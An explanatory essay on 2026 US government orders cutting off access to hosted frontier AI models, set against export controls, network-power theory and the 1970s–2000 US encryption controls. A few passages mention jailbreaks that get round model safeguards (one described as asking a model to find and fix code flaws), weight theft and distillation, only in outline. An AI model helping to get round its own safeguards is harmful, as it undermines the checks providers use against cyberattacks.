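# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models, compared with earlier controls on strategic technology

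## What a government restricts when it restricts access to an AI model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

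Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Long before such models existed, governments restricted access to other powerful technologies, including encryption, chipmaking machines and detailed satellite images. Many of those restrictions applied to something that changed hands, such as a machine, a file or a set of drawings. Most people who lost access to Fable 5 had never received such an item. They had sent questions to computers that ran the model for Anthropic and read the answers. What a government can do about this kind of access depends first on how a model reaches its users.

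### Weights, and three ways of delivering a model

A model is mostly a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines them as the parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and whatever the model has learned is stored in their final values.

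Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how developers might protect weights from theft. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. These prices are out of date, but the gap between them explains why weights are worth stealing. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could be inferred from them. A thief with all three can use the model without restriction or monitoring.

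Developers deliver models in three ways. One is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run such a model privately, without sending data back to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or withdraw it afterwards. A government cannot do so either. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

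A developer can also install a model on a customer's own machines while keeping the weights secret from everyone else. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Because the laboratory controls the hardware, OpenAI would presumably need its help to stop the model.

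The third way is hosting. The weights stay on computers run by or for the developer, and people reach the model over the internet through an app or an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests and receive answers. Hosting matters most here because the best models are usually hosted. In AISI's evaluations, the most capable models have consistently been ones whose weights the developer keeps private.

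### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer in Toronto wants a hosted model to find the fault in a payroll program. She first needs an account. She can sign up with an email address and a payment card, or her employer can sign up for the whole firm and get an API key, a long password that the firm's software attaches to every request. The provider can refuse to open the account or close it later, but it doesn't learn much about her. Her card has a country of issue and her internet connection has a rough location, but neither establishes citizenship, which the June order depended on.

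She then pastes in the code, types her question and sends the two together as a prompt. Encryption hides the prompt from eavesdroppers on the way, but the provider can read it because its servers have to decrypt it before the model can work on it. The provider can also check the prompt with a filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden requests, and reject it.

A prompt that passes goes to the machines that hold the weights, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic, so a government that wanted to interfere could approach more than one firm. The model produces its answer piece by piece, and the provider can stop it partway through. The provider can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June, so that requests from customers everywhere fail.

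The answer is sent back to Toronto, perhaps after a second filter has checked it, and the provider cannot retract it once it arrives. The weights never leave the host's servers, so a programmer who has asked ten thousand questions has no more of the model than when she started. Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is a partial exception, since the new model gains some of the old one's abilities.

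The last step is the log, a record that can include the account, the time, the prompt and the answer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable so that it could study and counter "jailbreaks", methods of getting round a model's safeguards. It added that the policy caused real difficulties with customers. A log can reveal a pattern that no single prompt shows, such as an account that plans an attack on a bank through forty prompts that each look harmless. The provider can then close the account, but it will already have answered some of the prompts.

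Someone who runs downloaded weights on her own computer goes through none of these steps. She doesn't open an account with the developer, and the developer has no log of her use.

### The vocabulary of export control

The June order was an export control, and the vocabulary of export controls comes from trade in goods. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called "dual-use". An infrared camera, for example, can find draughts in a house or soldiers in the dark. An export control is a legal rule that requires a seller to get the government's permission before such an item, or information about it, goes abroad or to a foreign person. In the United States, the statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

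The permission is a licence, which the National Law Review describes as an official authorisation to export, re-export or transfer restricted items. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to a BIS guide that the ship insurer Steamship Mutual reproduces. The manufacturer might therefore send a camera to a Norwegian fire brigade without a licence but need one to send the same camera to an army elsewhere.

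Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. This is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research organisation's guidance page, gives an example in which passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as exporting it to China. Technology can be released through ordinary acts such as reading plans, conversation and hands-on training, which are listed in SLAC's *Deemed Export*, written for a national laboratory in California. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected persons, as the Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains, and it does not cover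 fundamental research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The definition also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form in which people usually buy and run software.

BIS normally controls items by listing them in public regulations, but it can also write privately to one company. If it learned that the Ohio firm's cameras were reaching a hostile army, it could send the firm an "is-informed letter", and from then on the firm would need a licence for the sales the letter described. BIS also has milder letters, which warn a firm about a suspicious customer or ask it to look harder at certain orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that a company may read the milder letters as suggestions, although ignoring them counts against it in a later enforcement case, whereas an is-informed letter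 imposes a licence requirement. Is-informed letters let the government act quickly because it can skip the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually involves. In 2022 BIS sent them to chip companies ahead of its October rule on exports to China. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the letters cover items that aren't on any published list and that a recipient's competitor may not get one.

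Export controls on a camera are pointless if the foreign army can buy an equally good one from a Japanese firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.2 Foreign availability described* defines this situation, called "foreign availability", as one where an item of comparable quality is actually available from a non-US source in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. With AI models, it is hard to decide what counts as comparable. AISI found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That is a short lead compared with most controlled goods. Whether it is too short to be worth protecting depends on what the newest model can do that its predecessor could not.

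### Four things a restriction can cover

A government can restrict a model's weights, the use of the running model, particular outputs, or the chips on which models run. These measures affect different people, though news reports tend to group them together as "controls on AI".

A restriction on weights is the closest to a traditional export control, because weights can be sent. The United States adopted one in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule added advanced model weights to the control list, as the law firm Milbank described in *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). BIS never enforced it. A November 2026 rule removed weights from the list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even in force, such a control would not affect the programmer in Toronto, who never receives any weights.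 Rozenshtein observes that it would apply to the developer's own foreign employees, who might include the researchers best able to fix whatever worried the government.

A restriction on use directly affects the programmer who uses the model. The June order restricted use. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), interprets it as treating API access as a release of controlled technology. Whether US law supports that interpretation is in dispute. In practice, a use restriction blocks harmless questions, such as the one about payroll, along with dangerous ones.

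In June the government was mainly worried about certain outputs, chiefly help with cyberattacks. A restriction on outputs would leave the model running and require the provider to block those answers. This seems the most proportionate choice, but it depends entirely on the provider's filters, and Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible for any provider today. It is also hard to define which outputs to block. By Anthropic's account, the disputed jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. People who defend computer systems do this routinely, but attackers can also use a list of flaws.

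Before June 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening the rules on advanced chips for China since October 2022. Chips, like models, can be used remotely, and in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel through which China was getting computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is aimed at that channel. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure by which the rules compare chips. "Remote access" in this rule means renting computers on which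 to train or run a model, whereas the programmer in Toronto has remote access to a finished model that someone else runs.

How much any of these restrictions can achieve depends on the way the model was delivered.

| Restriction on | Published weights | Copy on the customer's machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Works only before publication | Can block delivery of a new copy | Misses ordinary users; affects foreign staff who handle the weights |
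| Use of the running model | No provider is in a position to enforce it | Probably needs the customer's cooperation | Provider can enforce a total ban within hours |
| Particular outputs | Holder can remove the safeguards | Depends on who runs the filters | Provider can filter, imperfectly |
| Chips | Limits the scale on which a holder can run the model | Limits the scale in the same way | Limits rival hosts; existing hosts can go on serving customers |

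### The claim and the evidence

The June order persuaded several observers that a broader change was under way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that a small circle of officials and companies increasingly decides who may use frontier models, as a matter of national security. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, sees a contest between governments and AI developers over who sets the terms of access. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said one aim of its new technology package was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

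The testable claim is that states take control of who may have a technology once it matters enough, and that hosting makes this easier. Evidence that states had tried to control important technologies and failed, or had given up because the controls were too burdensome, would count against the first half. Control here means that the people the state wants to exclude end up without the technology, so issuing an order is not enough. The June order exposed an ambiguity in the second half. Hosting made it very easy to cut off everyone, but the government had asked for the exclusion of foreigners, which the host could not do at short notice.

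Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each has a gap. Even on the much narrower question of foreign availability, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* warns that a single example of evidence is usually not enough. Theories of state power offer reasons why governments would want control and predictions of when they should get it, but a theory built on old cases may fit them too closely to apply to new ones. The historical cases show how controls fared over decades, including the failures, but there are few of them, and most concern things that people could carry away. Past cut-offs of online services are closer to the present question and show how fast a provider can act, though they seldom show what the excluded customers would have done otherwise. Legal texts set out what an agency may order, which is a poor guide to whether the order will work.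 Technical measurements such as AISI's can show how close the substitutes are, but only on certain tests and at a certain date. Economic data include the losses of sellers and buyers but don't separate them from the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. Surveys record what customers say they will do, often soon after a shock and before they know what switching would cost.

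## How theory explains state control of technology

One letter was enough to cut off every user of Fable 5, which fits a theory of state power published seven years earlier. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) wanted to explain how American sanctions on Iran could bind foreign firms with no presence in the United States. They studied the networks that carry money and information among many countries, whereas earlier work on economic pressure mostly looked at trade between pairs of countries, or at what a country would lose if it could no longer sell to a large market.

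### Hubs and the states that govern them

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Ties tend to concentrate on a few nodes, called hubs, because newcomers are more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections, and some services become more useful as more people join. The operator of a busy node also learns from its traffic, which gives others another reason to connect. Hubs can form this way without anyone planning them, and once a hub exists, a user gains little by leaving unless many others leave too.

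SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a messaging system owned by one New York bank. By 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries had come to depend on it.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also bar people from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The United States has done both with SWIFT. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) recounts that American agencies used SWIFT's records after September 2001 to pursue organisations that funded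 terrorist groups, and that in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

To control a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it, as well as laws and agencies through which to give orders. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, so it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. The United States used the internet for surveillance, collecting vast amounts of data from American technology and telephone companies, but Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that it had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did something close to that with an export-control letter. Either a statute written for other purposes already gave the department this authority, or the department exceeded its powers.

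A state can also have jurisdiction over infrastructure abroad that its companies own. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) applies the theory to cloud computing, where a few companies own data centres around the world. American law can require an American company to hand over data stored in Germany, so moving servers abroad doesn't necessarily put them outside American jurisdiction.

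The theory fits hosted AI models less well than it fits SWIFT. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, but the programmer in Toronto gets no better answers from a model because her neighbour uses it too. She can also send her requests to another company without persuading anyone else to switch. The high cost of training probably does more than network effects to keep the number of frontier developers small.

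Farrell and Newman have since tried to stop people from applying their term to every kind of economic pressure. Their *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021) limits it to coercion through shared networks. In a 2023 interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT, Farrell added that the target must have no very good alternative. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, for example, Chinese firms would pay more but would find coal elsewhere. By that definition, Fable 5 was a chokepoint only to the extent that the next-best model was a poor substitute.

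In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) proposes a similar test. In a true chokepoint, one country or a close alliance has a near monopoly, buyers can't find a substitute quickly, and the controlling country does far more damage to its target than to itself. Chinese face masks failed the test. The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Fishman thinks American AI models could become a chokepoint "of extraordinary reach" if the United States keeps its lead.

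It is doubtful that the United States has a near monopoly on AI models. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. The Chinese share among all users may well be lower, because OpenRouter passes requests to many different models and so attracts people who shop around. Even so, Chinese models would not be used this much if the United States had a near monopoly. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares the American hold over Fable 5 with Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz, but also notes that foreigners could turn to Chinese models a step behind the best. Iran's hold is stronger, because tankers in the Gulf have no alternative route that is nearly as good.

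### Building around the hub

Farrell and Newman ended their 2019 article by warning that when a government uses its leverage over a network, states that fear being cut off have reason to leave or build another, which would reduce that leverage. They thought American allies posed a greater risk to American leverage than rivals did, because allies control important nodes or could set up credible alternatives. The historian Harold James put the objection more sharply, in a passage that Stuster quotes: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse."

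The evidence is less clear than the aphorism suggests. Stuster points out that a rising power such as China would probably build its own institutions anyway, and that the possibility of a cut-off should itself make others prepare. Europe set up a payment channel to get round American sanctions on Iran, but many European companies still pulled out of Iran. However, alternatives can matter before they rival the hub. China's payment system now has about 1,700 participating institutions, far fewer than SWIFT, but Fishman regards it as an insurance policy that China could expand in a crisis.

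*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the argument mathematically. A dominant country tells foreign firms to comply with its demands or lose access to its services. A firm complies as long as the demand costs less than losing access, so the dominant country's power is the gap between what the firm earns with access and without it. Other governments foresee this and narrow the gap by subsidising alternatives at home. In the simplest version of the model, they all cut themselves off completely, and every country ends up worse off than if none had coerced others or defended itself against coercion. A dominant country that can commit to coercing less keeps more of its power, because others stay in its network.

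In the model, power rises faster than market share, as a standard demand formula illustrates. Let *s* be the share of a buyer's spending that goes to the dominant supplier, and suppose that a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by about 3%. Losing the dominant supplier then multiplies the buyer's costs by 1/√(1 − *s*). Costs rise 2.6-fold at a share of 85% and 4.5-fold at 95%. The target can therefore remove much of the threat without fully replacing the dominant supplier. A second supplier with a tenth of the market is enough, and in AI a model somewhat worse than the best might be too.

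Once there is a second hub, countries between the two powers can choose which to use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the data centres of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023 and tested what predicted which power's centres a country hosted. Countries that imported more from one of the two powers hosted more of its companies' centres. Countries with a history of conflict with that power were much less likely to host them, and the usual effect of conflict on trade explains only part of the difference. The researchers think governments in these countries were choosing for themselves rather than yielding to pressure from Washington or Beijing. That is plausible, but a correlation across countries can't show who made the decision.

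In November 2026, Farrell and Newman returned to the subject with Yeling Tan in *The Chokepoint Trap*. By then they were worried about defensive measures as well, and warned that the search for economic security would end in "geopolitical calamity".

### Five properties of a controllable technology

A state may have jurisdiction over a supplier and still fail to keep a technology from anyone. Whether it succeeds depends in large part on the technology, and five properties account for most of the difference in outcomes.

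The first is ease of copying, or how easily someone with one working specimen can make another. Encryption software can be copied with almost no effort, while a chipmaking machine is extremely hard to reproduce. Observability is the controller's ability to see who uses the technology and for what. Withdrawability is the ability to take the technology back after delivery. A company that hosts a model can do this, unlike one that has sold a camera. Jurisdiction is whether one state's law binds every important supplier. Foreign availability, a concept from export law, is whether buyers can get equivalents from outside that state's reach.

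Hosted and open-weight models differ on all five, and each difference yields a prediction.

| Property | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Control leaks slowly, through distillation or theft of the weights | Control fails once the first copies spread |
| Observability | The host notices suspicious patterns but often can't tell who is behind them | Nobody has a central record by which to sort users |
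| Withdrawability | A state can allow release and restrict later | Publication is the last decision a state can influence |
| Jurisdiction | An order to one firm is enough | Anyone with suitable hardware can become a supplier, in any country |
| Foreign availability | Control lasts until a rival offers an equivalent | The model becomes the alternative that weakens controls on others |

A government can wait longer to decide on restrictions if access can be withdrawn later. A machine-tool exporter has only one chance to refuse a sale, so officials have reason to refuse early. With a hosted model, they can let customers in, watch what happens, and remove part of the service if needed. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts "capability tiering", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system. A machine-tool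 maker can also sell weaker versions abroad, but it can't weaken a machine after delivery.

A state with jurisdiction over the supplier still has limited control. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an article in the journal International Organization, calls the handful of firms that dominate advanced AI "digital warlords" because they set the terms of access outside the control of governments. The June order is hard to reconcile with this view, since the company withdrew its best product on a Friday evening in response to a letter. Still, the government could exclude only groups that the company could distinguish.

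Foreign availability can defeat a control that is strong in every other respect, because the target needs only one other source. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. However, Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that China is considering tighter limits on exports of its most advanced models. If China imposes them, American controls could become more effective without any change in American policy.

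### When denial pays

A toy calculation shows how these properties combine. Let *h* be the harm that a government avoids in each month that its targets go without a model, *m* the number of months until they can get an equivalent elsewhere, and *e* the share of targets that the control really excludes. On the other side, let *C* be the immediate cost to everyone who loses the service and *D* the later loss of customers who no longer trust the supplier. Denial pays if

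*h* × *m* × *e* > *C* + *D*.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that *h* is 10, *e* is 0.8, and *C* and *D* total 32. If an equivalent is six months away, the benefit of denial is 10 × 6 × 0.8 = 48, which exceeds 32, but at three months the benefit is only 24. The break-even point is four months.

The government may also have a choice between a blunt control and a selective one. Suppose the selective control catches only 40% of the targets but costs 12 instead of 32, because most customers keep their access. With a technical lead of six months, the blunt control has the larger net gain, 16 against 12. With a lead of four months, the blunt control gains nothing and the selective one gains 4. The two are equal at five months, so the selective control is better when the lead is shorter than that, even though it misses most of its targets.

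The formula's terms affect one another, though it treats them as independent. If a cut-off leads foreign customers to finance a rival, and the rival arrives two months sooner as a result, six months become four and the whole gain from the blunt control disappears. Repeated cut-offs should also raise *D*, as customers come to expect the next one. This is another form of the objection about building around the hub.

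The value of *h* is also likely to change over time. A model that finds flaws in software may be most dangerous in its first weeks, before defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, so even a short delay could be very valuable. But defenders need such a model too, and a ban that stops them from making repairs reduces *h* and could make it negative.

### Two tests for when to control

Governments rarely write down such a sum, but they need some rule for deciding which models to restrict. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two such rules in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary could do with the tools already available. Under a capability-based test, they ask only whether the model has a sensitive capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Only the incremental-risk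 test requires an estimate of *m*, which is zero if an equivalent is already available.

The case for the incremental-risk test is that a control on something adversaries already have denies them little and has real drawbacks. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend itself in June, when it argued that other deployed models could do what had alarmed officials. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026) similarly argued that the order had not improved safety. The argument is strong if the other models come from abroad or have published weights, but weaker if they are hosted American models, because the government could restrict those as well.

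The test can also fail when models improve in small steps, because officials who compare each model with the previous one may never find a material increase, even if the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. They would do better to compare each model with what adversaries can obtain.

The best argument for the capability-based test is that mistakes may be irreversible. Hoefer writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", and a government that waits for proof of a new danger may get that proof too late. The Lawfare article is sceptical of export controls in general, but accepts that they could be justifiable for a model with offensive skills that, if its safeguards failed, would give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

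This argument is much stronger for weights than for hosted access. Publishing weights is irreversible, so a government has good reason to act beforehand on the capability alone. A hosted model stays with its host, which can withdraw it when evidence of danger appears. Withdrawal would not undo all the harm, since an attacker would keep the answers already obtained and might have distilled the model by then. For hosted models, the strength of the argument therefore depends on how much damage someone could do before the host noticed.

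The capability-based test is also easier to apply, and Hoefer suspects that this will matter more than the arguments. An agency needs current knowledge of every comparable model in the world to apply the incremental-risk test well, whereas the capability-based test only requires it to examine the model in question. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could describe as sensitive, so the easier test could subject most of the industry to controls. The US government already evaluates frontier models before release, under agreements with the major developers, but as of June 2026 it had published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

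### What theory cannot settle

The right policy depends partly on the government's aim, which theory can't supply. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter the attack by threatening to cut off supplies, it should encourage China to depend on American technology and hold the cut-off in reserve. It should cut off supplies now if it wants to weaken China beforehand. Washington could use Fable 5 for either purpose, but the calculation above covers only the second.

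Theory also doesn't show how fast a control pushes others to catch up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Chinese workarounds to chip controls as a rational market response, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a highly competitive model at far lower prices than its American rivals. It also acknowledges that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing power. The controls may have delayed Chinese models by less than Washington hoped while giving their developers a stronger reason to economise on computing power. The size of each effect depends on what those developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

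## The case of encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to slow its spread, largely because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, can read less of what it collects when people encrypt. The controls did not stop determined users, but they probably kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software for most of the 1990s. People often cite the case as proof that such controls fail, because encryption software lacks most of the properties that make a technology controllable.

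### Reviewing papers before publication

Until the 1970s, governments did most advanced work on cryptography, the science of codes, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. This was the start of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic.

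The following year, a member of the IEEE, an engineers' institute, warned the institute that presenting cryptography papers at a coming symposium could break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure legal support from their universities.

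Other pressure was official. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and didn't tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the office lifted both orders during 1978.

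In 1980 the NSA also told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals would seriously harm national security. It suggested that the applicants, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, seek NSA funding instead. The foundation funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classification, while officials reviewed it.

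That year the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary scheme in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA could ask for changes and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the outcome. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

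By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which remains the fullest account of the controls, reports that the scheme was still running that year. Its expert committee found that the NSA had asked for few changes and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm.

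The scheme's effect is harder to judge, since an author with a truly dangerous result could decline to take part. It was also easy to run, because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, but the most important ones had already been published. Diffie and Hellman's appeared in 1976, and Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman described RSA, the best-known public-key system, soon afterwards.

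### The 40-bit limit

When companies began to put encryption into ordinary software, the government relied on export controls. Encryption was on the US Munitions List, together with weapons, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The department could refuse a licence even if foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere, and companies couldn't challenge a refusal in court. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that companies could export mass-market programs under easier rules if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council committee found no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

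A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone without the key can try them all, which cryptographers call a brute-force search, and will on average find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and which banks used widely, had 56-bit keys.

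Researchers soon showed how weak 40-bit keys were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did it in the same time with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by linking about 250 computers.

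The MIT computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have taken 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit DES key would take about 2,750 years. The National Research Council committee recommended free export of DES in 1996 and expected it to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built from custom chips for less than $250,000. The table shows how long each machine would need to try every key.

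| Key length | Number of keys | $83,000 computer, 1996 | Custom machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years | About 10²⁰ years |

The committee assumed that computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months. By that rule, the 16 extra bits should have kept DES ahead for 24 years, but custom chips removed nearly all that advantage in two and a half years. It is easy to misjudge how long a technical lead will last by projecting the progress of the usual tools, because an attacker may build a special one. No such machine could break the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American edition.

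### Clipper, PGP and the retreat

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still open. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would scramble calls with DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government would split into halves and leave with two agencies. With every call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could collect both halves, unlock the copy and listen in.

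Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace the copy of the key with a forgery that the receiving chip would accept. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and investigators could not decrypt it. Few people outside government bought the devices.

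Meanwhile, strong encryption was circulating free of charge. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. US Customs began investigating him in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict books, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

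Officials had trouble defending their different treatment of code on paper and code on disk. In 1994 they told Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs. When he asked about the same programs on a diskette, they ruled that the diskette was a defence article.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This changed less than it appeared to, because Commerce didn't have to apply its usual rules on foreign availability to encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop, within two years, a way for investigators to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. Under the rules of January 14,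 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to private customers in any country except the seven that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but still had to report many of their sales.

By then, the government was under pressure to loosen the controls. Software companies wanted foreign sales, congressional committees had approved bills to loosen them, and the custom machine had shown that 56-bit keys were no longer safe. The government also risked losing in court.

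### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. American courts are very suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they speak, which lawyers call prior restraint. Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that it was regulating what the code could do. Clinton's 1996 order also justified the controls by the software's "functional capacity".

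In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

The decision is not binding precedent, though people still cite it as settled law. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999, a few months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The January 2000 rules then changed the legal question, and the appeals court returned the case to the trial judge. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it wouldn't apply the remaining rules to what Bernstein was doing, and told him he could come back if the government made a concrete threat to enforce them.

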